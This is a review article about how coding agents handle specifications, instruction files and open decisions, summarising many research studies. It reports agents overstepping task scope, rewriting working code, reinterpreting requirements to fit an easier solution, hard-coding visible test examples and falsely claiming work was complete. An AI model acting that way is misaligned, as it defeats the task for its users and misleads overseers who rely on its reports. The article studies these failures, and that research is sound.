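| Rule and example | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 60 of 60 |

This is close to the ideal test of whether a sentence in a specification controls a decision, because the researchers added the sentence and the software changed. In the identifier trials, the rule went against both the existing code and the agents' default. In a separate comparison, the rule succeeded in 60 of 60 trials whether it was in the task description or in the project's instruction file. In the four open-source projects, a rule in the instruction file raised the number of successes from 0 to 117 out of 120.

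The weak result for code examples comes entirely from Sonnet. The prose rule also had the advantage of stating that it took precedence over the existing code, which the example did not do. Few specifications contain such a statement. Zhu and colleagues didn't test a plain sentence such as "Identifiers are text", which gives the decision without its priority, so the 59 of 60 may overstate how well agents follow ordinary specifications. A single rule is also easier to follow than a long list of requirements, which agents sometimes fail to meet even when every one is stated.

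### When the written rule is out of date

Written rules strongly influence agents, which is a problem when the rules are wrong. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file required one convention and all the existing code used another. In one project, the instruction file required Python's "print" command for reporting messages, but the code used a logging system. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project, in 320 runs total.

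In the half of the runs where agents received no advice on how to handle the conflict, they followed the outdated file in 649 of 720 choices (90.1%) and the existing code in only 4.2%. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final reply in 79 of 80 runs, but generally followed the file anyway. In one reply it said that existing modules "go against CLAUDE.md", as if the code were at fault. Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs it rewrote working code to match the file, and in 17 of these the project's original tests then failed.

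In the other half of the runs, the researchers added one sentence to the user's instruction file. It told agents to follow the existing code when the documentation conflicted with it, and to report each conflict. The agents then followed the code in 91.4% of choices, stopped rewriting existing modules and passed every test.

Xu and Wu attribute the original behavior to how agents receive the instruction file and the code. The file reaches the model as an instruction, while the code arrives as the output of a file-reading tool. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that a team may want print used when its file says "use print". The agent has no obvious way to know whether the file is outdated or the team has just adopted a new rule and not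 yet changed the code.

Zhu and colleagues count an agent that follows a written rule against all the existing code as a success, and Xu and Wu count much the same behavior as a failure. Both are right about their own cases, which differ in whether the rule or the code reflects what the team wants. Xu and Wu's sentence has a drawback that couldn't appear in their experiment, because the instruction file was the outdated source in all 40 projects. If a team decides to switch its identifiers to text and records this in AGENTS.md before changing the code, an agent with the sentence would probably keep sending numbers. The request to report disagreements is safer, because a person can then decide which source to correct. With the sentence, both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs.

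Outdated instructions are a common problem. Xu and Wu cite a check of 356 public repositories that flagged possibly outdated references in the instruction files of 23% of them. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied three real outdated instructions from active projects in 732 runs with two models. One was a test command for a folder that had since moved. Agents used that command in 78 of the 80 runs that included it. It ran no tests, but the system reported success because of how the agents shortened its output. In 19 of 40 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5's first check of its own bug fix tested nothing.

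The agents usually recovered within a few steps, and they fixed the bug in nearly every run. None of them corrected the instruction, so the next agent would run into the same problem. Another of the three instructions pointed to an outdated code location, but agents never went there because their tasks didn't require it. An outdated path is a fairly mild case, since an agent that tries it will get an error or an empty result. An outdated convention gives no such warning, because the new code works even though it does something the team no longer wants.

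Mehtiyev and colleagues also summarize an earlier experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues, which compared a project's written standards with its code. Agents chose the better of two implementations in all scored decisions when a written standard agreed with the code, and in none when the standard required the worse option. Without a written standard, they chose the better one in 33%. That is far below the near-perfect copying that Zhu and colleagues found. The tasks differed, but the instruction to follow existing conventions may partly explain the gap.

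### Decisions the code doesn't reveal

Teams record some decisions outside the specification and the code, or only talk about them. In *Context-Augmented Code Generation*, Dillon and Varanasi (2026) measured how often an agent complies with such decisions. Their experiment tests a product made by their employer, Brief, that retrieves a team's recorded decisions for coding agents.

The experiment used a web application built for the purpose, 15 decisions recorded in Brief, and eight tasks. Each task involved two or three decisions that an agent would probably get wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 always planned the work and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the code. Working from the code base alone, Claude Code earned 46% of the available points, averaged over three runs per task. With Brief, it earned 95%.

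The first task is to add a CSV export to a dashboard, with a button and a choice of dates. The team in this scenario has to log every data export for security audits. The code base contains a function for this, but nothing in the code shows that exports have to use it. Claude Code built a working export that left no record in the audit log. A user would not notice the problem, and a test derived from the request would not detect it.

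Dillon and Varanasi report that, without Brief, the agent never complied with decisions that were invisible in the code. This is true but rests on only two decisions, each of which came up in a single task. One was to put new features behind a switch the team can turn on and off, and the other was to manage configuration settings with a certain library. The result is unsurprising, since an agent can hardly follow a rule it has no way to discover.

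The abstract also claims that the agent complied with every decision that was visible in the code, but the paper's table contradicts this. Of the eight decisions marked as visible, Claude Code followed five every time and one only half the time, and it missed the other two. One of the two it missed was the project's convention of keeping tests next to the code they check. In another task, the agent found existing functions for splitting a long list into pages, concluded that someone had already built the requested feature, and changed nothing.

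The 49-point gain from Brief is hard to interpret. Brief also wrote a specification with acceptance criteria before coding began and answered the agent's questions during the work, so the retrieved decisions may account for only part of the gain. The agent without Brief had a limit of 5 minutes per task, while the agent with Brief had 30. Runs without Brief lasted about 5 minutes on average, so the limit may have cut some of them short. Dillon and Varanasi also selected the decisions to create a gap and stored them in Brief. They acknowledge that this makes the evaluation partly circular, and suggest testing the specification and the retrieved decisions separately.

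### Libraries, storage and access checks

The same benchmark shows a few of the agent's larger choices. When asked for a dark mode setting that "persists across sessions", Claude Code stored the setting in the browser, which satisfies the request, but the user has to choose dark mode again on another device. The version with Brief stored it in the application's database. For a new search endpoint, Claude Code omitted the authentication wrapper that the team required, although it restricted the results to the user's team. These are single tasks with one pair of models, but they show that an open decision can involve security or the design of the whole feature.

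The choice of library also matters, because a project may depend on one for years. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research showing that language models favor Python and widely used libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that agents working on real projects mostly import libraries commonly used with the language. In TypeScript, for example, their most common imports include React and Next.js, two popular tools for building websites. The new libraries they added to projects were disproportionately for testing or development, rather than for running the finished program.

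The study presents this as cautious behavior, which is plausible, but the imports are weak evidence of what agents choose by default. An agent that imports React usually does so because the website already uses it, so most of these choices probably follow existing code. Agents' defaults matter more in an empty repository, where there is no code to copy and the first libraries shape the code that follows. Spec Kit's "plan" command prompts developers to name their technologies at this point, which seems sensible.

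### How far the task extends

A request also leaves open what the agent may touch along the way. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless chores, such as tidying a folder that also held the only copy of a website's passwords. In a pilot with 76 scenarios, they ran each prompt with and without a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to do. GLM-4.6, running in Claude Code, overstepped in 0.0% of runs with the paragraph and 17.1% without it, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 3.9% and 15.8%. The researchers had chosen these scenarios by hand, and the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points when they also varied other features of the tasks. The software around the model made a large difference too. In a bigger set of 500 scenarios, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before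 continuing.

Agents must also make unspecified decisions during ordinary maintenance, since a change to one file often requires changes to others. In a pilot with 40 tasks, *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) compared agents that received an explicit description of each file's role with agents that didn't. The descriptions reduced unnecessary edits from 56 to 22 and missing edits from 62 to 34, so the improvement didn't come simply from editing less. Only 18 of the 40 results were fully acceptable with the descriptions, up from 9 without them.

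### Whether agents notice a gap and ask

An agent could avoid many of these problems by asking the developer, but in most of the experiments above it couldn't, because the researchers ran the agents unattended. Claude Code therefore reported outdated instruction files only after it had written the code. It might have raised some of these conflicts earlier if a developer had been present.

Asking also requires the agent to notice that something is missing. Claudino and colleagues cite research showing that agents struggle with this even when a question would improve the result. A contradiction between a file and the code is probably easier to notice than a gap, because the agent can see both sides of it. For example, nothing in a request for a CSV export points the agent to an unmentioned audit rule.

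Several benchmarks from 2026 test whether agents ask good questions. *ClarEval* (2026) starts with clear programming problems and has a language model make them ambiguous, for example by removing the goal or a necessary constraint. If the original says to sort a list in descending order, the vague version might leave out the order, and the agent should ask about it. Because the original problems are clear, the researchers know the right answer for every gap. But ClarEval's prompt tells the agent to ask whenever an instruction is ambiguous or lacks critical details, so a good score wouldn't show that the agent asks without being told to. Developers can, however, put a similar line in their own instruction file.

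*SWE-Clar* (2026) is closer to a real project. It gives nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the same 100 requests for new software, and another model plays the client who answers their questions. The benchmark scores the clarification and the finished software separately, which is useful because an agent might ask about everything and still build the wrong program, or ask nothing and guess correctly. Unlike many real clients, the simulated one has requirements that someone has already worked out. *Asking What Matters* (2026) also uses a simulated user, but treats it as an open question whether users can answer what an agent asks. A product manager can probably say whether cancelled orders belong in the export, but may have no idea which text encoding the accountant's software needs.

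In both SWE-Clar and *Asking What Matters*, the agent asks its questions before it starts coding, so neither covers questions that come up only once it is under way, such as how long the export's download link should work.

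## Tests of whether agents carry out what the specification states

An agent can leave a decision out of the software even when the specification states it clearly. Benchmarks usually check for such failures by running the finished program against tests the agent never sees. When the task is to change an existing project, some tests check the requested behavior and others check that everything else still works. The agent has to pass all of them to complete the task.

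Benchmark designers hide the tests because an agent that can see them may build only what they cover. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that far more programs pass a visible set of tests than meet the specification, since the tests try only a few of the possible inputs. In one part of *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), five models in Codex each built ten AI applications, such as a translator for scientific PDFs, from written requirements and two example cases for each. The researchers graded the results on six hidden cases, which also covered requirements that the examples left out. In 11 of the 50 runs, the finished software scored at least 90 of 100 points on the examples, but these 11 averaged 9.9 points on the hidden cases. One of them had the two examples written into its code. The tasks are unusually hard, so the gap is probably smaller in everyday work.

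Failures are often much narrower than this. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, examined Kimi K2.7 Code on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks that add features to existing projects. One task listed 20 requirements, and the 18th was to put two functions inside a tracking component. The model wrote both but put them outside it. The program passed 121 of 137 tests of the new feature, and the other 16 all required the functions to be in the specified place. The model had apparently met 19 of the 20 requirements, but the task counts as failed. This was typical, as the median failed run passed 86% of the tests of the requested behavior.

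### How 95% per requirement becomes 36% per task

If an agent met each requirement with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, it would meet all 20 requirements of a task with a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To meet all 20 in nine out of ten tasks, it would need a success rate of 99.5% per requirement.

An estimate of how many tasks an agent completes in full depends heavily on the assumption that its misses are independent. Across 100 tasks with 20 requirements each, an agent with a 95% success rate per requirement misses 100 of the 2,000 requirements. If it misses one in every task, it completes none in full, but if it misses all 20 in five tasks, it completes the other 95. A benchmark therefore has to report both the success rate per requirement and the share of tasks completed in full.

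Agents' failures cluster in some tasks. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OctoBench*, scored agents against checklists with an average of 32.7 items per task. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, passed 85.64% of the items and completed 28.11% of the tasks in full. If failures were independent, it would be expected to complete only 0.6%. Some items don't apply in every run, but even with half as many items, the expected rate would be about 8%. One reason may be that some instructions are much harder to follow than others. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found that compliance with rules in instruction files was strongly bimodal. Compliance with each rule tended to be either high or low, so an average describes few of them well.

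### What agents fail to do most often

Hidden tests check only the finished program, so they can't show whether an agent reproduced a bug before fixing it. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) therefore checked both the code and the record of the agent's actions. Its 358 tasks came from real GitHub issues, and a language model added about eight constraints to each, based on 78 types of instruction that developers give coding agents. Some constraints were linked, for example because one had to come before another. Fixed rules checked the simpler constraints, and a language model judged the rest.

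The best of 19 combinations of model and coding tool was Claude Opus 4.8 in Cline, an open-source coding agent. It met 70.1% of the single constraints and 63.7% of the links between them, but met every constraint and link in only 19.0% of the tasks. It fixed the underlying issue in 43.6% of the tasks, so at least 24.6% ended with a working fix that broke some part of the instructions. The next best combination, GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenCode, another open-source tool, complied fully in 12.3%. The test did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Sol.

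The table shows seven of the ten categories, averaged over 14 combinations that don't include Opus.

| Kind of constraint | Example | Share met |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Cite the changed file and line numbers | 41.0% |
| Workflow | Reproduce the bug before fixing it | 50.1% |
| Use of tools | Run the command again after editing | 55.7% |
| Testing | Add a test that reproduces the bug | 56.6% |
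| Code implementation | Catch specific errors, not all errors | 63.9% |
| Scope of the change | Modify at most three files | 66.6% |
| Dependencies | Add no new outside library | 72.4% |

Agents did best where they could comply by leaving something alone, and worst where they had to take an extra step or describe their work accurately. They had particular trouble with order, complying in 46.7% of cases when one action had to come before another, compared with 58.1% when they only had to satisfy two constraints together. The 46.7% figure is less certain, because the judging model's assessments matched those of human engineers less closely on order than on simpler constraints.

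Most of these constraints concern how the agent works, so they are closer to an instruction file than to a specification. The rule that users must sign in before downloading the order export would fall under code implementation, where agents did better than average. The 19.0% is therefore not an estimate of how many specifications an agent carries out in full.

The strict score also has flaws. It counts a task as a failure even if the instructions rank one constraint above another and the agent correctly sacrifices the lower one. Five engineers also reviewed the constraints from 50 tasks and judged 6% of those constraints impossible to meet or an obstacle to the task. With eight constraints per task, and flaws spread independently, about 39% of the tasks would contain at least one flawed constraint (1 − 0.94⁸). No agent could then get close to 100%, though the highest achievable score would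 still be well above 19.0%.

### Settling for an option that doesn't meet the requirement

Some of these failures happen after the agent has already thought of the right solution. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents*, call this specification satisficing, after the economist Herbert Simon's term for choosing an option that is good enough. It has three conditions:

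1. The agent considers an option that meets the requirement as the task description states it.
2. It commits to another option that it has considered, which does not meet the requirement.
3. It accepts this second option for a reason that does not follow from the task description.

The first condition excludes requirements the agent overlooked, and the third excludes choices the agent itself regards as mistakes. Wang and Zhang base the definition on Zave and Jackson's satisfaction argument, in which a specification fulfills a requirement only under certain assumptions. A satisficing agent adds its own assumption, which makes its choice appear to meet the requirement.

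The main example comes from cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into structured objects. The task was to let the library keep the fields it could convert when others failed. A method called "refine" would later use new data to fix the failed fields "while preserving structured fields", meaning the ones already converted. If field A has been converted, B and C have failed, and the new data contains values for A and B, the method should repair B and leave A unchanged.

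The agent, which ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, first considered applying new data only to the failed fields, which is correct. It then noticed that C, which had no new data, would lose its original error message. The task didn't require keeping the message, but the agent tried to keep it by merging all the old input with all the new data, which allows the new value of A to replace the old one. In its reasoning, it called this "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable", and it reinterpreted "preserving" to mean that the converted fields would still be present in the result. The code failed two of 69 tests.

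The agent could have met the requirement and kept the error message. In a later attempt, it kept the old input and applied new data only to the failed fields, which preserved both A and the error for C. That code passed all 69 tests.

Wang and Zhang distinguish four types of reason. Suppose the specification for the order export says, "The file contains all of the user's orders." An agent could depart from it for any of them:

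| Type of reason | What the agent might conclude |
|---|---|
| Intended reinterpretation | "All orders" means all the orders currently on the screen. |
| Narrowed scope | Nobody will have more than 10,000 orders, so the export can stop there. |
| Lowered standard | The last 12 months are good enough. |
| Perceived conflict | The download also has to be fast, so the export can leave out old orders. |

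### Getting the agent to report its choices

Asking an agent to look for its mistakes doesn't help much if it doesn't regard its choice to handle a requirement differently as a mistake. Wang and Zhang's remedy, Satisfix, interrupts the agent just before it writes code with a message presented as coming from the people who wrote the task description. The agent is told that they may revise the description and is asked to advise them by reporting where it has concluded that a requirement could be handled differently, what it plans to do, and why. Satisfix then tells the agent that those people didn't send the first message and that the task hasn't changed. The agent then has to list the alternatives to each reported choice, check them against the description and decide again.

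With GPT-5.6-Luna, Satisfix raised the share of DeepSWE tasks solved from 44.25% to 50.22%, averaged over four runs, or about seven more tasks out of 113. The cost per task rose from $0.64 to $0.90. Self-Refine, an established method in which the model repeatedly criticizes and revises its own work, solved 46.24% at $2.02 per task. Satisfix also raised the share solved by DeepSeek V4 Flash from 53.32% to 57.08% and by Qwen3.8-27B from 42.26% to 47.79%.

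Wang and Zhang then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, with one run per version:

| Version, with GPT-5.6-Luna | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full method | 49.6% |
| Report only, without reconsidering each choice | 47.8% |
| Direct question, without the advisor role | 43.4% |
| Request to reread the task and look for mistakes in the plan | 44.2% |
| Unmodified agent | 43.4% |

The advisor role appears to account for most of the gain. Rereading the task description alone barely raised the score, which suggests that the agent hadn't just forgotten it. However, scores varied by about three percentage points between runs of the same version, so the 1.8-point difference between the first two rows could easily be chance.

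In one run, GPT-5.6-Luna's reports contained 90 cases of satisficing in 61 of the 113 tasks, most often a reinterpretation. DeepSeek V4 Flash's reports contained 227 cases in 105 tasks, most often a narrowed scope. Nobody checked whether each reported choice violated the requirement, so these figures don't show how often agents broke requirements. They also include cases where the agent was still undecided. Two AI systems classified the cases, and one of the researchers resolved their disagreements. The message also asks for departures, so an agent may invent some to report.

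The unmodified GPT-5.6-Luna agent did slightly better on the 61 tasks with such reports (47.1%) than on the other 52 (40.9%), so a report is not a sign that the agent was about to fail. The better evidence for Wang and Zhang's explanation is that Satisfix added 8.6 percentage points on the 61 tasks and only 1.4 on the rest. Even with Satisfix, the agent failed half of all the tasks, so satisficing that this method can correct explains a minority of failures.

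### Limited ability, long documents, ambiguity or judgment

Suppose a specification requires people to sign in before downloading an order export, but the agent's code lets them download the file without signing in. The agent may have tried to build the sign-in check and failed, or lost track of the rule during a long session. It may have thought the rule applied only to the page with the download button. Or it may have decided that an emailed link should work without a password because that is more convenient. The finished code could be identical in all four cases.

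Zhu, Lei and colleagues used a language model to label the likely reasons for 20,726 failures in ANCHOR. The model attributed 38.2% to the agent missing the constraint, 21.9% to the agent giving it low priority and 5.2% to limited ability. These labels are guesses based on the constraint and the judge's explanation. The first two causes are especially hard to tell apart, because an agent that ignores a rule without saying so looks the same as one that missed it.

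Other results suggest that agents fail more often because of limited ability than because they overlook requirements. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents that were told only that their work had failed verification, and had one chance to repair it, fixed between a tenth and a third of their failures. When they were also told which test had failed, they fixed between a quarter and a half. If they had mainly been overlooking requirements, this specific reminder should have solved most cases. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) found that agents' statements about how code works or what their changes would do were more than twice as likely to be wrong as their statements about the task. An agent may therefore understand that users must sign in before downloading a file, and still put the check in a place where the download bypasses it.

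An agent may not notice that it has failed to meet the specification, because its own tests don't check the required behavior. In 75.3% of the failed runs in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), the agent either skipped a relevant check of what the user would experience or tested a substitute, such as an internal function.

Training can improve a model's limited ability, though. Mehta and colleagues trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks from their employer, Surge AI. They rewarded the model for each check it passed, but gave it no reward if a change to existing code broke something that had worked. In their own runs, the number of DeepSWE tasks it solved rose from 30 to 49. In the task with 20 requirements, the trained model put the two functions in the right place. Mehta and colleagues argue that the original model already had most of the necessary knowledge and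 had to learn to complete tasks, which fits this example well.

The evidence that long documents cause failures is mixed. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found no detectable difference in compliance between instruction files of 25 and 500 lines, but compliance tended to fall as the agent wrote more code in a session. The test used a deliberately trivial instruction, and agents might miss a complicated rule more easily in a long file. In *CodeSpec* (2026), text-based designs did clearly worse than executable ones only on tasks with more than 3,000 words of instructions, and those tasks were also harder. In ANCHOR, full compliance fell as the number of linked constraints in a task grew, from 11.2% to 4.2% in one of the two coding tools. But agents met individual constraints about as often in large groups as in small ones, so much of the fall may be the same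 compounding as in the 36% example rather than confusion caused by length.

Ambiguous wording probably explains some failures too. Two-thirds of the misread requirements in *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* were errors of scope, where the agent understood the requirement but applied it to more or fewer cases than the task intended. Vague specifications make such errors more likely, but they can still occur when the specification is clear. In one of Mehta and colleagues' examples, the specification required default values to work in both named and unnamed functions. The model built and tested only the unnamed form, although the specification included an example of the named form.

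If an agent knew a rule and was able to follow it, its own judgment remains a possible explanation for not complying. Besides satisficing, this may include skipping steps to save effort. *VISTA* (2026) required agents to build websites from screenshots and descriptions, then compare each page with them. The records of 73.0% of runs contain no such comparison. Codex can view images, but it never opened a screenshot in 71.1% of its runs. Lack of ability therefore doesn't explain Codex's failure, but it may have lost track of the instruction.

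Each of these explanations has a different remedy. A clearer sentence helps if the specification is ambiguous, and an automatic check helps if the agent lost track of a rule. If the agent is satisficing, it has to disclose its reason before building on it. None of these remedies will help much if the agent can't write the code.

### When the specification is wrong

A departure from the specification can also be an improvement. Suppose the specification requires the order export to use commas, and also requires the file to open in separate columns in the accountant's German version of Excel. With the usual German settings, Excel splits columns at semicolons, so the two requirements conflict. An agent that writes semicolons breaks the first requirement but gives the accountant a file that works. A hidden test that checks for commas would still fail it.

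Benchmark authors have had to deal with such errors in their own specifications. Wang and Zhang used a revised version of the benchmark SWE-bench Pro because some of the original task descriptions contradicted their tests. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) had agents build software and tests from draft specifications, then attributed each failure to the agent or the specification. It corrected the specifications and repeated the process until they caused fewer than 5% of the failures of agent-written tests. Without this kind of review, benchmark scores may count specification errors as agent failures.

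The agent in the cattrs example was reasonably concerned that losing an error message would make a problem harder to diagnose, but this didn't justify its choice, because it could have met the requirement and kept the message. An agent has a better case for departing from a specification if the specification contradicts itself, or if following it would clearly defeat its stated purpose. Even then, the agent may be wrong about the purpose, so it should raise the problem with the person who can decide.

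A developer could use Wang and Zhang's first message without pretense, because the person who wrote the specification can revise it. Before coding, the agent would report that it plans to use semicolons, and the developer would either correct the specification or insist on commas. Reporting first would also catch some perceived conflicts that aren't real.

Relying on an agent's final report depends on the agent reporting honestly, which AgentSWE suggests is more likely for some statements than for others. Wang, Qian and colleagues compared 61 final reports with the records of the work and found nine that falsely claimed something was complete. They found no other false claims. The records contradicted none of the reports that admitted a partial failure, so a developer with little time should check the claims of success first.

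## What happens when one specification is implemented more than once

Developers can look for decisions that a specification leaves open by having several agents, or one agent several times, build software from it and comparing the results. Monperrus (2026) recommends this as a test of ambiguity in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*. He takes the idea from N-version programming, an older method for making software more reliable, in which separate teams write the same program so that one team's mistake shows up as a difference in output.

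For the order export, a developer could have three agents build the feature, run all three versions on the same 200 orders and compare the files. If one file gives times in UTC and another in local time, the developer can check what the specification says about time zones. The same goes for points on which the files agree:

| | The specification settles the point | The specification leaves it open |
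|---|---|---|
| **Versions differ** | At least one agent didn't follow the specification | The developer has found an open decision |
| **Versions agree** | The sentence worked, or the agents would have done this anyway | The agents share a default or copied the same code |

Differences between versions are more informative than agreement, because agents with a strong default can make the same choice even when the specification leaves it open. If agents pick their usual option nine times out of ten, two independent versions make the same choice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and ten versions all agree 35% of the time. With defaults as strong as those Zhu and colleagues measured for minor choices, ten versions would show any difference less than 3% of the time.

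Comparing implementations also reveals differences only in what the developer checks. Monperrus suggests comparing visible behavior such as commands and output formats. Three implementations could produce identical CSV files but differ in who can download them, so the developer would also have to try each download link without signing in.

### A coding agent that built another coding agent

Monperrus also used repetition to support a bolder claim, stated in his paper's subtitle, "The Specification Is the Program". He had a language model write a 926-word specification for a simple coding agent. It covers the command-line options, how the agent handles conversations, tools and errors, and the loop in which it receives a task, calls tools and reads the results. He gave the specification to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the prompt "implement the spec in a single python file".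 The resulting agent worked without manual edits. He then gave that agent the same specification and prompt, and it wrote a second coding agent. He checked both programs against the specification by hand.

Monperrus compares this to bootstrapping, where a compiler translates its own source code. But a compiler contains the rules for translating a program, while the generated agent contains only the loop and sends the programming work to a language model. A model therefore wrote the code both times, and Monperrus doesn't say which one the new agent used.

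Equivalence is also a weaker standard here than it can be for compilers, whose developers can check that successive generations are identical. Monperrus calls his two agents indistinguishable "under the specification", so they may still differ in anything it leaves open. If it doesn't set a default limit on the number of rounds an agent may take, one program could stop after 20 and the other after 50, and both would satisfy it.

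The model probably already knew a lot about coding agents. Several are open source, including Cline and OpenHands, and many of them use a similar basic loop. Monperrus doesn't report a useful control, which would have been to ask Sonnet 4.6 for "a simple coding agent in one Python file" without the specification and see how much of the result was the same. He reports that earlier or smaller models produce invalid or incorrect programs from the same specification, so some of what the program needs must come from the model.

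The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that a short specification and a capable model can be enough to recreate a working program of a familiar kind. Monperrus leaves open whether this extends to specifications of 10,000 or 100,000 words. He points to Attractor, a project by the company StrongDM, published only as a specification of about 34,900 words. He also cites a team at OpenAI that built a million lines of code with Codex in five months without writing any by hand. He calls that code regenerable but doesn't mention anyone regenerating it.

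### Exchanging specifications between agents

*Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents* (Grynets, Ilchuk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a specification drafted by one agent works for another. The researchers asked each agent for a program that converts scripts from one database, Oracle, to another, PostgreSQL. Kiro drafted a specification of about 1,597 lines, and Google's Gemini, working in the Antigravity development environment, drafted about 193. The researchers then had agents build the converter from their own specification or another agent's, and tested the converters on 1,802 Oracle scripts with known PostgreSQL versions.

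The table shows how many of the converted scripts were valid SQL (the language both databases use) and how closely, on a scale from 0 to 1, their structure matched the known versions. The researchers used Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, with Spec Kit.

| Agent that built the converter | Whose specification | Valid SQL | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro | Kiro | 33.7% | 0.21 |
| Kiro | Gemini | 43.5% | 0.31 |
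| Gemini | Gemini | 45.5% | 0.69 |
| Gemini | Kiro, first run | 0.0% | 0.08 |
| Gemini | Kiro, second run | 2.3% | 0.02 |
| Copilot | Copilot | 43.5% | 0.26 |
| Copilot | Gemini | 63.0% | 0.51 |
| Copilot | Kiro | 43.4% | 0.55 |

Longer specifications did not always give better results. Kiro did better with Gemini's specification than with its own, which was eight times as long. Gemini failed almost completely with Kiro's specification, although Copilot used it about as well as its own, or better on structure.

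The study is smaller than it looks from its 1,802 scripts, because each row describes one converter, and a single bug in that converter can ruin hundreds of scripts. The researchers report repeating only one exchange, in which Gemini used Kiro's specification and built two very different converters that failed in different ways. In the first run, the text of the converted scripts overlapped considerably with the known versions (a score of 0.68 out of 1), though none of it was valid SQL. In the second run, the overlap was only 0.035.

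Other differences in the table may also be due to chance. In a separate round, tuning raised Kiro's share of valid SQL to 57.8% and Copilot's to 73.0%, a bigger difference than most exchanges of specifications made. The paper doesn't identify the model versions or explain what the tuning involved. It also reports 43.51% valid SQL for both Kiro with Gemini's specification and Copilot with its own, which may be a coincidence or an error. None of the converters was good enough to use unattended. Where the researchers measured it, at most 2.4% of the scripts from the converters in the table ran without changes. This is a low estimate because the test database was empty.

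### Letting an agent rewrite the specification

Grynets and colleagues also had Gemini and Copilot each rewrite Kiro's specification in its own preferred form before building the converter. The share of SQL that was valid rose from almost nothing to 43.6% for Gemini but fell from 43.4% to 14.1% for Copilot. Copilot's structural similarity also dropped, from 0.55 to 0.03.

The researchers conclude from Gemini's improvement that part of the problem was how Kiro's specification presented its information. This is plausible, since Gemini had no other source for the requirements. But they don't report comparing the rewritten documents with the original, and an agent that rewrites 1,597 lines can drop a requirement, add one or decide something the original left open. Such a change may explain Copilot's decline. A team that uses this method should compare the rewritten specification with the original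 before the agent writes any code, and keep the original as the reference.

A third approach was to give the agents a search tool, so they read only the relevant parts of the specification. Grynets and colleagues consider this the most robust choice when nobody knows whether an agent can use a specification, because only this approach was on the "Pareto frontier" for both agents, meaning that no other approach matched or beat it on both valid SQL and structural similarity. For Copilot, however, the gain from searching was too small to recommend it. Compared with reading the whole document, searching raised valid SQL by only 0.11 percentage points, or about two scripts, while structural similarity fell from 0.55 to 0.29.

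### A library with no code

Some developers have published specifications for others to implement. On 8 January 2026, Drew Breunig released whenwords, a library that turns timestamps into phrases such as "3 hours ago". As he explains in *All You Need is Specs?* (2026), it contains no code, only a specification of about 500 lines, 125 test cases and a short prompt that tells an agent to implement the five functions in a chosen language. Breunig used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 to try Ruby, Python, Rust, Elixir, Swift, PHP and Bash, and also made a version from Excel formulas. He reports that Claude succeeded "in one shot" in every language.

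Part of this success comes from the prompt. Breunig's installation instructions tell the agent to turn the test cases into a test file and run it until every test passes. "One shot" therefore means one request from the user, and the agent may have corrected its code several times before finishing.

How completely examples can specify software also depends on the kind of software. In *A Library with no Code* (2026), Lyndsay, who prepared a workshop on whenwords for software testers, likens testing the library to testing pure functions. A pure function always gives the same output for the same input and has no other effects, so an input-output pair fully describes its behavior for that input. The order export is harder to describe this way because its result depends on the database, the user's permissions and the time of the download.

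Breunig doesn't report any differences between the versions, or a comparison on inputs outside the 125 cases. As a simplified example of how versions could differ, suppose a specification requires only rounding to whole hours, and the tests cover exactly two hours and exactly three. For 2.5 hours, Python's standard rounding function gives 2 and JavaScript's gives 3, so one version would display "2 hours ago" and the other "3 hours ago", though both pass the tests. Adding a test for 2.5 hours would settle the result for every language. Implementing a specification in several languages can thus reveal decisions the specification leaves open but several Python versions would all make the same way.

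### Symphony and the decisions it leaves open on purpose

OpenAI used this method on Symphony, its program for coordinating coding agents. In *Building Symphony* (frantic.im), its developer says he extracted the specification from an existing implementation, then repeatedly asked Codex to implement it in different languages, evaluated the results and filled the gaps he found. According to OpenAI, Codex built the Elixir version in one shot and later versions in TypeScript, Go, Rust, Java and Python, and "succeeded in every language".

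OpenAI doesn't define success or list the ambiguities it found. The main outside source is Gabriella Gonzalez, whose attempt in Haskell failed. She published her result on Haskell for all in March 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI's announcement, so she may have used an earlier draft of the specification. On Hacker News, she mentions that people have told her a more common language would have worked better, and she doubts that agents can reliably even "permute their training data". If those people are right, her case against Symphony's specification is weaker, but part of the success in other languages also came from the model's training on those languages.

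OpenAI's *Symphony Service Specification*, which has 2,169 lines in one published copy, labels some behavior "implementation-defined". Each implementation must document what it chose, but the specification doesn't prescribe a choice. Some of these choices are important. For example, one implementation may automatically approve every command that a coding agent wants to run, while another asks a person first, and both can conform to the specification.

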